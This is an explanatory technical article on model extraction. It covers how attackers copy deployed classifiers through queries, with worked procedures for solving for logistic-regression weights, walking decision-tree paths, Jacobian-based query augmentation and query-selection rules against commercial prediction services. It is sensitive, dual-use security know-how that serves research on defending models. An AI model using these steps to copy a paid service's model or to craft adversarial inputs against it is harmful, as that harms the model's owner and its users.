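# Stealing deployed classifiers with synthetic queries, from whole models to LoRA adapters

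## What model extraction is and how its success is measured

Model extraction, also known as model stealing, means building a copy of a machine-learning model by sending it inputs and studying its outputs. The target is usually a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. The owner usually keeps the model on a server and charges customers for each prediction. Customers never see the model itself, but if they collect enough inputs and the model's answers to them, they can use these pairs to train a copy.

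In *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this on a commercial product. Clarifai sells a classifier that labels images safe or unsafe to view at work, for $1.20 per thousand images. The researchers didn't know the classifier's architecture or training data. They collected 5,000 images of both kinds from public sources and trained their own network on them without labels, so that it learned which images resemble one another. Then they sent Clarifai the images their network was least certain about, retrained the network on the answers, and repeated the process. After 1,800 queries, which cost $2.16 in total, its classifications matched Clarifai's on 95.1% of test images. The researchers had told the company in advance.

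That figure somewhat overstates the method's success, because random guessing would match any two-class service half the time. Zhao and colleagues also attacked two classifiers that they had trained themselves on Microsoft's Azure platform. Their copy of a classifier for 17 kinds of flower matched the original on 50% of test images after 1,500 queries. Their copy of a classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign matched the original on about 47% after 4,000 queries, even though those queries came from the original's own training images.

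*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) points out that a service may plan to recover its training costs by charging for predictions, and a customer who holds a copy of the model can stop paying. Other attackers want a copy to help them attack the original. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) call this motive reconnaissance in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. The attacker can inspect the copy's weights and use them, for instance, to find small changes to an image that make the original misclassify it (adversarial examples). Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, add that a copy also makes it easier to recover training data.

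The model under attack is called the victim, $f$, and the attacker's copy is the substitute, $\hat f$. The query budget is the largest number of inputs the attacker may send, and it reflects both the price of queries and the risk of detection. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) point out that an attack may stop improving well before it reaches this limit, and that papers often don't distinguish the budget from the number of queries after which the attack stops improving.

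The victim model can return a hard label, which names only the top class, or a soft label, which gives a probability for every class. Real services often return scores for just the top few classes. It is a little unclear how common hard labels are. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) states that many commercial services return only the top class, but six of the seven products that Zhao and colleagues listed two years earlier returned scores for several classes.

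### Four measures of success

Take $N$ test inputs $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$, and let $f(x)$ stand for the class the victim names. The expression $\#\{i : \ldots\}$ stands for the number of inputs for which the statement after the colon holds. Task accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly, and agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is the share on which victim and substitute name the same class:

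$$\text{task accuracy}(\hat f) = \frac{\#\{i : \hat f(x_i)=y_i\}}{N}, \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{\#\{i : \hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\}}{N}.$$

Relative accuracy puts the substitute's score in proportion to the victim's:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{task accuracy}(\hat f)}{\text{task accuracy}(f)}.$$

Agreement can rank substitutes differently from task accuracy and relative accuracy. Suppose the victim classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. One substitute also gets 900 right, but all 100 of its mistakes fall on images that the victim gets right. Both models are then correct on 800 images, and they disagree on the other 200 because exactly one of them is wrong on each. The substitute's task accuracy is 90% and its relative accuracy is 100%, but its agreement is only 80%. A second substitute repeats all of the victim's answers, including the mistakes, except on 50 images where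 the victim is right and the substitute is wrong. Its task accuracy is 85% and its relative accuracy is 94.4%, but its agreement is 95%. The first substitute is the better classifier, but the second is more useful for finding where the victim fails.

When both models are accurate, agreement can be high even if they share few errors. Jagielski and colleagues trained a victim to 95.75% task accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. With 4,000 queries they obtained a substitute with 93.29% task accuracy, 97.4% relative accuracy and 93.99% agreement. Its agreement exceeds its task accuracy by 0.70 points, which equals the share of images on which it repeats a victim's error minus the share on which it corrects one. Since the victim errs on only 4.25% of images, the repeated errors can make up at most about 2.5% of the test set, or about three-fifths of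 the victim's errors.

The fourth measure, transferability, concerns adversarial examples. The attacker alters test inputs slightly until the substitute changes its answer, and then tries the altered inputs on the victim. If $x'_1,\dots,x'_M$ are the altered inputs that fool the substitute, then

$$\text{transferability} = \frac{\#\{i : f(x'_i)\neq f(x_i)\}}{M}.$$

Transferability depends heavily on how much the tester may alter each image. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, 43% of the altered images fooled the victim when each pixel value changed by 0.03, and 83% did when it changed by 0.06, with the same substitute model. (They counted every altered image that the victim misclassified, a slightly looser definition.) Oliynyk and colleagues found that the limit on changes ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 across published work, and concluded that published transferability scores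 can't be used to compare attacks. The term "attack success rate" is also ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues use it for transferability, while the first paper on extracting LoRA adapters, which are small trained additions to a public model, uses it for relative accuracy.

### Three goals

The right measure of success depends on the attacker's goal. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three goals, after ruling out a fourth, recovering the victim's exact weights. Queries alone cannot determine these weights, because different weights can produce the same outputs. In a network built from rectified linear units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ does not change the network's output for any input.

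The most demanding remaining goal is functional equivalence, which requires $\hat f(x) = f(x)$ for every possible input, including inputs unlike any in the task, where $f(x)$ is the whole output and not just the top class. In the worst case this is infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks of width $3k$ that give a non-zero output only in a tiny region of the input space. Finding that region takes on the order of $p^k$ queries, where $p$ is the number of values each input feature can take. For 8-bit pixels and a width of 30, that is $256^{10}$, or about $10^{24}$. Ordinary trained networks need not be this hard to extract, and the same paper describes a practical attack that directly recovers a functional equivalent of a two-layer network. However, the attack needs the victim's raw scores in double precision, which is far more than a typical service returns.

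Agreement on a task distribution is a more modest aim. The attacker fixes a distribution $\mathcal{D}_F$ of inputs and tries to maximise the probability that the two models name the same class on a random draw from it:

$$\max_{\hat f}\; \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_F}\big[\hat f(x)=f(x)\big].$$

Measured agreement between models depends heavily on the distribution of test inputs. Jagielski and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the same labelled data from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. The models agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of adversarial examples and 60.2% of inputs made of uniform random noise. Fixing both sources of randomness raised agreement on ordinary images only to 93.7%, because of small variations in the graphics hardware's arithmetic. Even an attacker with the victim's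 entire training set would therefore have fallen short of full agreement in this setting. The models had a task accuracy of about 90%, and the limit on agreement could differ for other datasets and training procedures.

Task accuracy is the easiest of the three goals, since the substitute has no need to reproduce the victim's mistakes:

$$\max_{\hat f}\; \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_A}\big[\hat f(x)=y\big],$$

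where $\mathcal{D}_A$ is the true distribution of inputs with their correct classes. The substitute may even overtake the victim. This is the natural goal for a thief who wants a working product, and agreement is the natural one for reconnaissance.

### Extraction and distillation

Training a substitute closely resembles knowledge distillation, which compresses a large model (the teacher) into a smaller one (the student). The standard account, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), starts from the idea that the probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong answers are informative. A picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. A student that learns these relative probabilities learns something about how the teacher generalises.

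A classifier produces a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for each class, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Hinton and colleagues add a temperature $T$:

$$q_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

At $T=1$, logits of 5, 2 and 0 for car, truck and carrot become about 95%, 5% and under 1%. At $T=4$ they become 57%, 27% and 16%, and the student now has a much stronger signal about the two losing classes. The distillation loss combines the teacher's softened probabilities $p^{(T)}$ with the true label $y$:

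$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)},q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\lambda)\,H\big(y,q^{(1)}\big), \qquad H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i\log q_i .$$

Here $q$ is the student's output, $H$ is the cross-entropy, and $\lambda$ sets the balance, generally giving the teacher's term more weight. The gradients of the teacher's term shrink as $1/T^2$, so without the factor $T^2$, changing the temperature would also change the balance.

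On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the large network of Hinton and colleagues made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when it learned from the true labels alone, and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20. They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they raised its bias towards that class by an amount tuned on the test set. The large network's output probabilities for 2s and 8s contain a good deal of information about 3s, so the queries used for extraction need not include good examples of every class.

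Like distillation, extraction trains one model on another's outputs, but it drops most of the rest of the setup. The owner of a distillation teacher trains the student or permits the training, whereas the victim's owner has not consented and is trying to sell what the attacker copies. The attacker also usually lacks the training data and the true labels, and so cannot use the second term of the distillation loss, which needs those labels. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) trains its substitute image classifier using only the cross-entropy between the victim's probabilities and the substitute's.

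The lack of logits, which Orekondy and colleagues count as another handicap, only partly limits the attacker. If the service returns the full set of probabilities, the attacker can raise each to the power $1/T$ and rescale them to sum to 1, which gives exactly what the victim's softmax would have produced at temperature $T$. Jagielski and colleagues did this in their attack, with $T=1.5$. This is impossible with a hard label, which contains no probabilities.

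The attacker has no access to the teacher's gradients either. Hinton's method doesn't use them, so an attacker who already has suitable images doesn't need them. They become useful when the attacker has to create inputs. Someone with the teacher's weights can calculate how to alter an input to get a desired change in the output, while an outside attacker needs further queries to find this out.

### What the attacker knows

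Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker knows at the outset, starting with data, which they divide into four grades. An attacker targeting a flower classifier might have images from the same distribution as the victim's training set, other photographs of flowers, photographs of unrelated things, or no real images. The last grade is called data-free, though its boundary is disputed. They call an attack data-free if its substitute model trains on no real data, even if the model that generates the queries learned from real photographs. They concede that an attack using such a generator relies on real images as much as one that sends the photographs directly.

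The next factor is the form of the output, which can be hard labels, soft labels, or explanations, such as a map of the image regions that drove the decision. Then there is the architecture, which the attacker may or may not be able to match. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites earlier work in which knowing the architecture raised agreement, but the effect can be slight. Zhao and colleagues used a ResNet50 substitute against four victims with different architectures on CIFAR-10. Agreement ranged from 78.5% to 79.8% and was highest for the ResNet50 victim, by a few tenths of a point.

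Earlier papers tended to overlook pre-trained weights. A substitute has an advantage if it starts from a network already trained on a large public image collection, and a larger one if the victim started from that network too. In *Knockoff Nets*, for example, both the victims and the main substitutes started from weights trained on ImageNet, a public collection of over a million labelled photographs. Oliynyk and colleagues wanted to include pre-trained weights in their classification of published attacks but could not, because so many papers don't report them.

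Two extraction attacks can be compared fairly only if they assume the attacker has the same knowledge. Query budgets and scores are results that can be compared directly on a common test set, but the attacker's knowledge determines how hard the problem was. On CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues reached 87.98% task accuracy with 250 queries, while a data-free attack by Truong and others, cited by Zhao and colleagues, reached 88.1% with 20 million. The second attack used 80,000 times as many queries for nearly the same score, but its attacker had no images, while the first held all 50,000 of the victim's training images and lacked only their labels. When Jagielski and colleagues ignored the unlabelled images and trained only on the victim's 250 answers, task accuracy fell to 53.35%.

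Giving the data-free attack real images would not fix the comparison, because the attack is meant to work without them. If we ignore pre-trained weights, four grades of data, three forms of output, and a matching or different architecture give 24 settings. Oliynyk and colleagues found no published attack on image classifiers in a quarter of them.

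## From labelling invented inputs to attacking prediction services, 1996 to 2017

Craven and Shavlik (1996) were the first researchers to train one model on another's answers to invented inputs, and they owned both models. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, they converted a neural network into a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests that a person can read, to find out what the network had learned.

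Each test in a decision tree divides the training examples among the branches, so the tests lower down usually rest on very few of them. One of the data sets covered 303 heart patients, and after four even splits only about 19 of them would be left at each node. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, makes up for this shortage by inventing examples and using the network to label them. For a given node, it lists the conditions an example must meet to get there, then draws a random value for each feature within those conditions, following the frequencies in the training data. In the experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 real and invented examples to choose each test.

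On the heart data, TREPAN's trees agreed with the networks on 94.1% of test patients. The trees' accuracy on the task itself was 81.8%, compared with 84.5% for the networks and 71.0% for trees that a standard algorithm, C4.5, grew from the training data alone. TREPAN's more flexible tests explain at most part of its gain over C4.5, since another algorithm with the same kind of test but no network to query reached only 74.6%. The other three data sets showed the same pattern, with smaller gaps. Craven and Shavlik noted that TREPAN does not use the network's internals and would work on other opaque models. An attacker needs this property, but TREPAN also used the network's training data, which an attacker usually lacks.

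Later researchers used the same trick to make models smaller. *Using a Neural Network to Approximate an Ensemble of Classifiers* (2000) trained one network on artificial examples that an ensemble, a group of models that vote, had labelled. In *Model Compression* (2006), Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil did this with a new way of inventing examples, called MUNGE. TREPAN draws each feature separately and so can combine values that never occur together. MUNGE instead mixes the features of real examples that already resemble each other. A later write-up with code, *Model Compression and MUNGE*, restates the procedure, which runs as follows:

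1. Copy the training set.
2. For each example in the copy, find its nearest neighbour.
3. Go through the features one at a time. With probability $p$, exchange the two examples' values for that feature, and otherwise leave them alone.
4. If the feature is numerical, make the exchange inexact. Draw each example's new value from a normal distribution centred on the other's old value, with a standard deviation equal to the gap between the two values divided by a constant $s$.
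5. Save the altered copy, and start again from step 1 until there are $k$ copies.

Suppose two similar patients are aged 40 and 46, and $s=2$. If MUNGE randomly selects age for an exchange, it draws the first patient's new age from a normal distribution with mean 46 and standard deviation 3, and the second's from one with mean 40 and the same standard deviation. *Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation* (2020) likens MUNGE to a few steps of Gibbs sampling, a standard method that redraws one feature at a time based on all the others.

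The ensemble then labels the invented examples, and a small network trains on them. The small networks of 2006 had about a thousandth as many parameters as the ensembles they imitated. Hinton and colleagues describe their work on distillation as a further development of this approach.

### Querying a classifier as an attack

A year before MUNGE, Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, had already considered what an enemy could learn from queries. Their main example is a spammer who wants a message to pass a filter. Earlier work had assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly, which is unrealistic. Lowd and Meek asked how much a spammer could find out by sending test messages, and they measured success by the cost of the changes needed to get through:

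$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|.$$

Here $x^a$ is the message the spammer would ideally send, $x$ is the altered version, and Lowd and Meek use $a_i$ for the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. The spammer needs only enough information about the filter to find a low-cost $x$ that passes, not a full copy of it.

They gave efficient algorithms for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and label an input positive if $w\cdot x + \beta > 0$. With continuous features, the attack starts from one message that passes and one that doesn't, and tests the point halfway between them. It keeps the half whose ends have different labels and repeats. Ten tests narrow the gap to about a thousandth of its original width, which gives a point almost exactly on the boundary, where $w\cdot x+\beta \approx 0$. With two features, the boundary is a straight line, so two such points determine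 it. With $d$ features, it generally takes $d$ points. These points give the weights up to a common scale, which doesn't affect the labels.

### Solving for the weights

Commercial prediction services made the attacker's job much easier, because they returned probabilities as well as labels. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues begin with logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability:

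$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = w\cdot x+\beta .$$

The attacker chose $x$ and received $p(x)$, so the only unknowns on the right are the $d$ weights and $\beta$. Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns. The attacker needs $d+1$ independent equations to determine them uniquely, because fewer would leave infinitely many solutions.

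For $d=2$, suppose the secret model has weights 2 and −1 and $\beta = 0.5$. Three queries are enough:

| Query | Probability returned | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.50 | $\beta = 0.50$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.50 | $w_1+\beta = 2.50$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.50 | $w_2+\beta = -0.50$ |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives $w_1=2$ and $w_2=-1$. Any three points would work unless they lie on one line, because then the third equation adds nothing to the first two. Random points almost never lie on one line, so the attacker can pick all the queries in advance and send them in one batch.

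Tramèr and colleagues copied a logistic regression for each of their two-class data sets this way, with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same class as the originals on every tested input, and the probabilities differed by less than $10^{-9}$. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, not on the size of the training set.

Rounding the probabilities doesn't help the owner much. If the service in the example returned only two decimals, the attacker would get weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a $\beta$ of 0.49. In tests on models with several classes, rounding to four or five decimals made no difference, and even with two or three decimals, the attack did far better than one that used only labels.

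A logistic regression with $c$ classes has $c(d+1)$ unknowns, and the equations are no longer linear. The attacker has to search for weights that reproduce the returned probabilities, much as in ordinary training. One query per unknown was enough for a perfect copy on every data set tried. The search also works on neural networks with one hidden layer, but less reliably, because it can end at weights that fit imperfectly. For a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknowns, trained on census records, 2,225 queries gave 98.68% agreement between the copy and the original on test data, and 11,125 queries gave 99.96%.

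Such a copy can also expose the people in the training data. An earlier attack on a model that identified 40 people by their faces needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one recognisable face, or around 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy without querying the original again.

### Following the paths of a decision tree

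Equation solving fails on decision trees because a tree's output doesn't vary smoothly with its input. Each input ends at one leaf, and all inputs that end at the same leaf get the same class and confidence score. Tramèr and colleagues' path-finding attack uses the class and score to identify the leaf.

Suppose an input with size 50 and colour red gets a certain class and score. The attacker keeps the colour fixed and tries sizes 0 and 100. If both answers differ from the original, the tree must test size on the path to this leaf, and repeatedly halving the intervals between sizes finds the thresholds, say 40 and 60. The attacker then returns to size 50 and tries the other colours. If every other colour changes the answer, the rule for this leaf is "size above 40 and at most 60, colour red". Each new answer reveals another leaf, which the attacker explores in the same way until no new ones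 appear.

BigML, a service that hosted such trees, also accepted inputs with missing features, which allows a faster version of the attack. When a tree reaches a test on a missing feature, it stops and returns an answer for that point. An empty input therefore stops at the top. The attacker fills in one feature at a time, and only the feature that the top test uses will change the answer. The same procedure then works on the next level down. On a 318-leaf tree for tax data, this reduced the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609, and both versions copied the tree perfectly.

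Missing features also help when several leaves share an answer. One tree about steak preferences had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct answers. The basic version of the attack failed to find many leaves and matched the tree on 92.45% of test inputs, while the faster version matched it on all test inputs.

Those tree experiments ran offline, on public trees that the researchers had downloaded from BigML. They also attacked the live services, using models that they had trained in their own accounts:

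| Service | Model | Data set | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Circles (two synthetic features) | 278 | 28 s |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Iris flowers | 644 | 68 s |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 s |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 s |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit applications | 1,150 | 631 s |

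Each Amazon copy matched the original on every tested input, and the BigML attack recovered the tree's exact rules. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, the most expensive copy cost 15 cents. By default, Amazon's service sorted numerical features into bins before the model used them, and it didn't tell customers the bin edges. The researchers found the edges by looking for values at which the output jumped, then solved for the weights as before.

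### Retraining on labels alone

A service could defend itself by returning only labels. Tramèr and colleagues tested this defence by training copies on labelled queries, and compared several ways of choosing the queries. The simplest is to draw inputs uniformly at random. A more careful method, adaptive retraining, works in rounds, like the attack on Clarifai. Each round sends inputs near the current copy's decision boundary, where its predictions are least certain.

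For two-class logistic regressions, adaptive retraining reached over 99% agreement with 827 queries on average, while Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050 to work well. Both needed far more than the 41 queries that were enough when the service returned probabilities.

On neural networks, carefully selected inputs worked little better than random ones at the budgets tested. With 100 random label-only queries per unknown weight, or 108,200 per network on average, the copies agreed with the originals on 99.16% of test inputs. When the networks also returned probabilities, 5,410 queries had been enough for over 99.9% agreement. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that an attacker who needed still more label-only queries would save money over paying for predictions.

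### Copies that only have to mislead the original

The networks in that experiment took at most 105 features. Even a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and almost every random setting of them looks like static. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tried training substitutes on random noise, and the substitutes failed to learn. The attack they published instead, which appeared at a conference in 2017, starts from a few real images and alters them. It is therefore not data-free, though it needs very little data. The attacker sees only labels and works in rounds:

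1. The victim labels every image in the current set $S_\rho$, where $\rho$ is the number of the round.
2. The attacker trains a substitute from scratch on these labels.
3. The attacker makes one altered version of each image, adds these to the set, and returns to step 1.

The rule for step 3 is called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation:

$$S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \,\cup\, \big\{\, x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \hat f_{f(x)}(x)\big) \;:\; x \in S_\rho \,\big\}.$$

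Here $\hat f_{f(x)}(x)$ is the substitute's score for the class the victim predicted. The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how this score responds to each pixel (the Jacobian contains these responses for every class). The sign function keeps only the sign of each response, so every pixel with a non-zero response moves up or down by the same amount $\lambda$, which was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker moves the pixels this way to collect more labels in the directions where the substitute's output changes fastest. The gradient is computed on the substitute, so choosing the new images requires no queries.

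The set doubles each round, so $n$ starting images become $n\cdot 2^\rho$ after $\rho$ rounds. To limit this growth, Papernot and colleagues later altered only 400 randomly chosen images per round after the third. Six rounds starting from 100 images then took 2,000 queries instead of 6,400. They also found that reversing the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds gave a closer copy.

Their main target was MetaMind, an online service that trained image classifiers automatically. They uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and got access to a classifier with 94.97% task accuracy. They then doubled a set of 150 other MNIST images six times, and used the resulting 9,600 labelled images to train a substitute with 81.20% task accuracy. Finally, they took 10,000 test images and shifted each pixel by 0.3 in whichever direction increased the substitute's error, which left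 the digits readable. MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the altered images, including the few it would have got wrong anyway.

The researchers trained a second substitute starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. After 6,400 queries its accuracy was only 67.00%, but MetaMind still misclassified 78.72% of the altered images. With a simple logistic-regression substitute, 800 queries were enough to reach misclassification rates of 96.19% against a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google.

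Here too, transferability depended on the size of the change. With a victim that the researchers trained themselves, it was 85.22% when pixel values changed by 0.5 and 22.35% when they changed by 0.25.

A linear example shows why such a rough copy can work. Suppose the victim adds up 784 pixels, each with a weight of $+m$ or $-m$. An attacker who knew every sign could shift each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the right direction and change the total by $784\,\varepsilon m$. If the substitute has the wrong sign for a quarter of the pixels, 588 of the shifts help and 196 hurt, so the total still changes by $392\,\varepsilon m$, half the maximum. This may well be enough to move an image across the boundary, and it uses only the signs of the substitute's weights. Real networks aren't linear, but Papernot and colleagues found that their substitutes' gradients were correlated with the victims'.

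They concluded that a substitute's accuracy has no strong relation to transferability. In one experiment on traffic signs, a substitute with 60.12% task accuracy did at least as well as two with 71.42%. Their comparison of nine architectures on MNIST fits this conclusion less well. The three substitutes with the lowest task accuracy, around 70%, had transferability between 43% and 54%. Five with task accuracy between 74% and 80% had transferability between 61% and 66%, and the most accurate, at 82.81%, had 75.74%. Architecture may explain some of this. The most accurate substitute had the same design as the victim, and the largest drop in transferability came from removing the convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. The results do support the weaker claim that an attacker can fool a classifier with a copy that would be a poor replacement for it.

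### Exact weights of deeper networks, 2020 to 2026

Carlini and others began extending equation solving to deeper networks in 2020, treating extraction as a codebreaking problem. Their attack relies on a network of rectified linear units being linear except where some unit switches on or off. At a switching point $x$ of a first-layer unit with weights $w$, a small step $\delta$ gives $F(x+\delta)+F(x-\delta)-2F(x) = c\,|w\cdot\delta|$, where $F$ is a raw output score and $c$ is a constant. Repeating this with different steps reveals $w$ up to scale and sign. The attacker then works out the sign and moves on to the next layer. According to *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, the 2020 attack recovered 100,480 parameters from a network with one hidden layer, using about 3 million queries, but at most 4,020 from networks with two or three hidden layers. All of these networks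 had been trained on random data. *Beyond Slow Signs* recovered a 16,721-parameter digit classifier with two hidden layers in 98 minutes.

These attacks needed raw scores, and it took several more years to remove that requirement. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, were the first to carry out the whole attack on trained deep networks using labels alone. They look for points where a switching boundary meets a decision boundary, then use a new method to work out the signs from those points, usually with no further queries. The target networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, and the copies matched them on over 98% of inputs. Those inputs were random noise, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on real images. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and can send arbitrary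 numbers as inputs, and that the network is fully connected and runs at high precision. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to know the architecture for convolutional networks. A convolutional unit responds only to a small patch of the image, so most of its recovered weights are zero, and the positions of the others reveal the size and spacing of the patches. Liu and colleagues recovered the exact architecture of every network they tested, from raw scores and from labels, with only a few additional queries.

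## Querying with unrelated images and random text, 2018 to 2020

Attacks that solve for exact weights work only on small networks. To copy a full-size image classifier, an attacker has to train a substitute on its outputs, so the choice of query images matters a great deal. Random points had been enough to copy logistic regression models. In *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019) sent 100,000 images of random pixels to each of the classifiers they tested, which had 12 convolutional layers. Their copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier agreed with the original on 10.6% of test images, about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

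Noise worked poorly because the victim models assigned most of it to a few classes. The CIFAR-10 classifier labeled most of it "frog", and a classifier of handwritten digits labeled most of it 6. A substitute trained on almost no examples labeled "horse" can't learn which images belong in that class. Noise worked better on traffic signs, where the substitute reached 45.5% agreement with the victim over 43 classes, but that would still be a poor copy.

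### Photographs of the wrong things

Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018), in *Copycat CNN*, sent photographs instead. They took 3.42 million pictures from ImageNet and another public collection, discarded the original labels, and trained a substitute on the victim's hard labels. The three victims classified seven facial expressions, nine kinds of object, and satellite images with or without a pedestrian crossing. The copies' relative accuracy was 93.7%, 98.6% and 99.2%, respectively. Each copy also beat a network trained on a smaller set of suitable images with correct labels.

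Some of the photographs were related to the task, since ImageNet has many dogs, ships and trucks, which were among the nine objects. The satellite images better test whether unrelated photographs work, though they have only two classes. The victim and substitute also shared an architecture, and both started from pre-trained weights.

Labelling the same 3.42 million pictures with Microsoft's commercial service for recognising emotions in faces cost $342 and took almost four days. The copy reached 97.3% relative accuracy, scoring 34.1% on the test faces against the service's 35.1%. This is weak evidence that the copy matches the service, because with scores this low the two could still disagree on most images. Sending 65,660 pictures of faces instead cost $6.57 and produced a copy that scored 35.4%.

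### Knockoff Nets

Orekondy and colleagues attacked victims with far more classes and used far fewer queries. Their attacker sent 60,000 ImageNet pictures and received soft labels. The table gives the task accuracy of each victim and its two substitutes, one trained on randomly drawn pictures and one on pictures that a learning algorithm selected.

| Victim's task | Victim | Random pictures | Selected pictures |
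|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 68.0% | 69.7% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 47.7% | 44.6% |

Random ImageNet pictures were enough for the copy of the bird classifier to reach 89% relative accuracy, even though only about 1% of the bird species have their own ImageNet category. ImageNet does contain many other birds, however. The copy of the retinal-scan classifier did worst, as ImageNet contains no retinal scans, but it still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing.

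The selection algorithm uses reinforcement learning, so choices that have earned high rewards become more likely. It arranges ImageNet's categories in a tree, with 30 broad groups above the narrow categories. At each branching, every option $z$ has a score $H(z)$, and a softmax turns these scores into the probabilities $\pi(z)$ of picking each option.

At the bottom of the tree it sends pictures from the category it has reached, calculates a reward $r$ from the victim's answers, and updates the scores of the options it picked:

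$$H(z) \leftarrow H(z) + \alpha\,(r-\bar r)\,\big(1-\pi(z)\big).$$

Here $\bar r$ is the recent average reward, and the step size $\alpha$ shrinks as the algorithm picks $z$ more often. When an option's reward is above the average, the algorithm becomes more likely to pick it and less likely to pick the alternatives beside it.

Orekondy and colleagues studied three rewards, which they rescaled and added when using more than one. Suppose the victim gives a picture probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for sparrow, finch and jay. The certainty reward is the gap between the top two, 0.5, and it favours pictures that resemble the victim's training data. The diversity reward adds up the amounts by which probabilities exceed their recent averages. If those averages were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, only sparrow exceeds its average, and the reward is 0.4. This stops the algorithm from sending only sparrows. The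 loss reward is the cross-entropy between the victim's probabilities and the substitute's, and it is high for pictures on which the substitute matches the victim poorly.

Compared with random selection, which was already a strong attack, this method gained between 0.8 and 3.4 points on three of the victims and lost 3.1 points on the eye scans. With pictures from OpenImages, a collection of photographs from Flickr, it gained between 0.3 and 4.5 points. Orekondy and colleagues also report that a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service could cost as little as $30.

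### Choosing pictures without category labels

The Knockoff Nets algorithm needs a category for every picture in the attacker's collection, but the attack in *ActiveThief* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses a pool of 120,000 unlabelled ImageNet pictures. The victims return only hard labels. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attacker sets aside 2,000 random pictures to check the substitute and trains a first version on another 1,000. The attacker spends the other 7,000 queries in ten rounds of 700, retraining the substitute from scratch each time.

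Before each round, the attacker runs the current substitute on the rest of the pool and then applies a selection rule. The uncertainty rule picks the pictures with the highest entropy,

$$-\sum_j \hat p_j(x)\ln \hat p_j(x),$$

where $\hat p_j(x)$ is the substitute's probability for class $j$. An even split between two classes gives 0.69, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. This rule can select many pictures that are nearly the same, so Pal and colleagues also tried a diversity rule called K-center. It picks the picture whose probabilities are furthest from those of every picture already chosen:

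$$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\;\min_{c\,\in\,\text{chosen}} \big\|\hat p(x)-\hat p(c)\big\|_2^2 .$$

It then adds $x^*$ to the chosen set and repeats the calculation.

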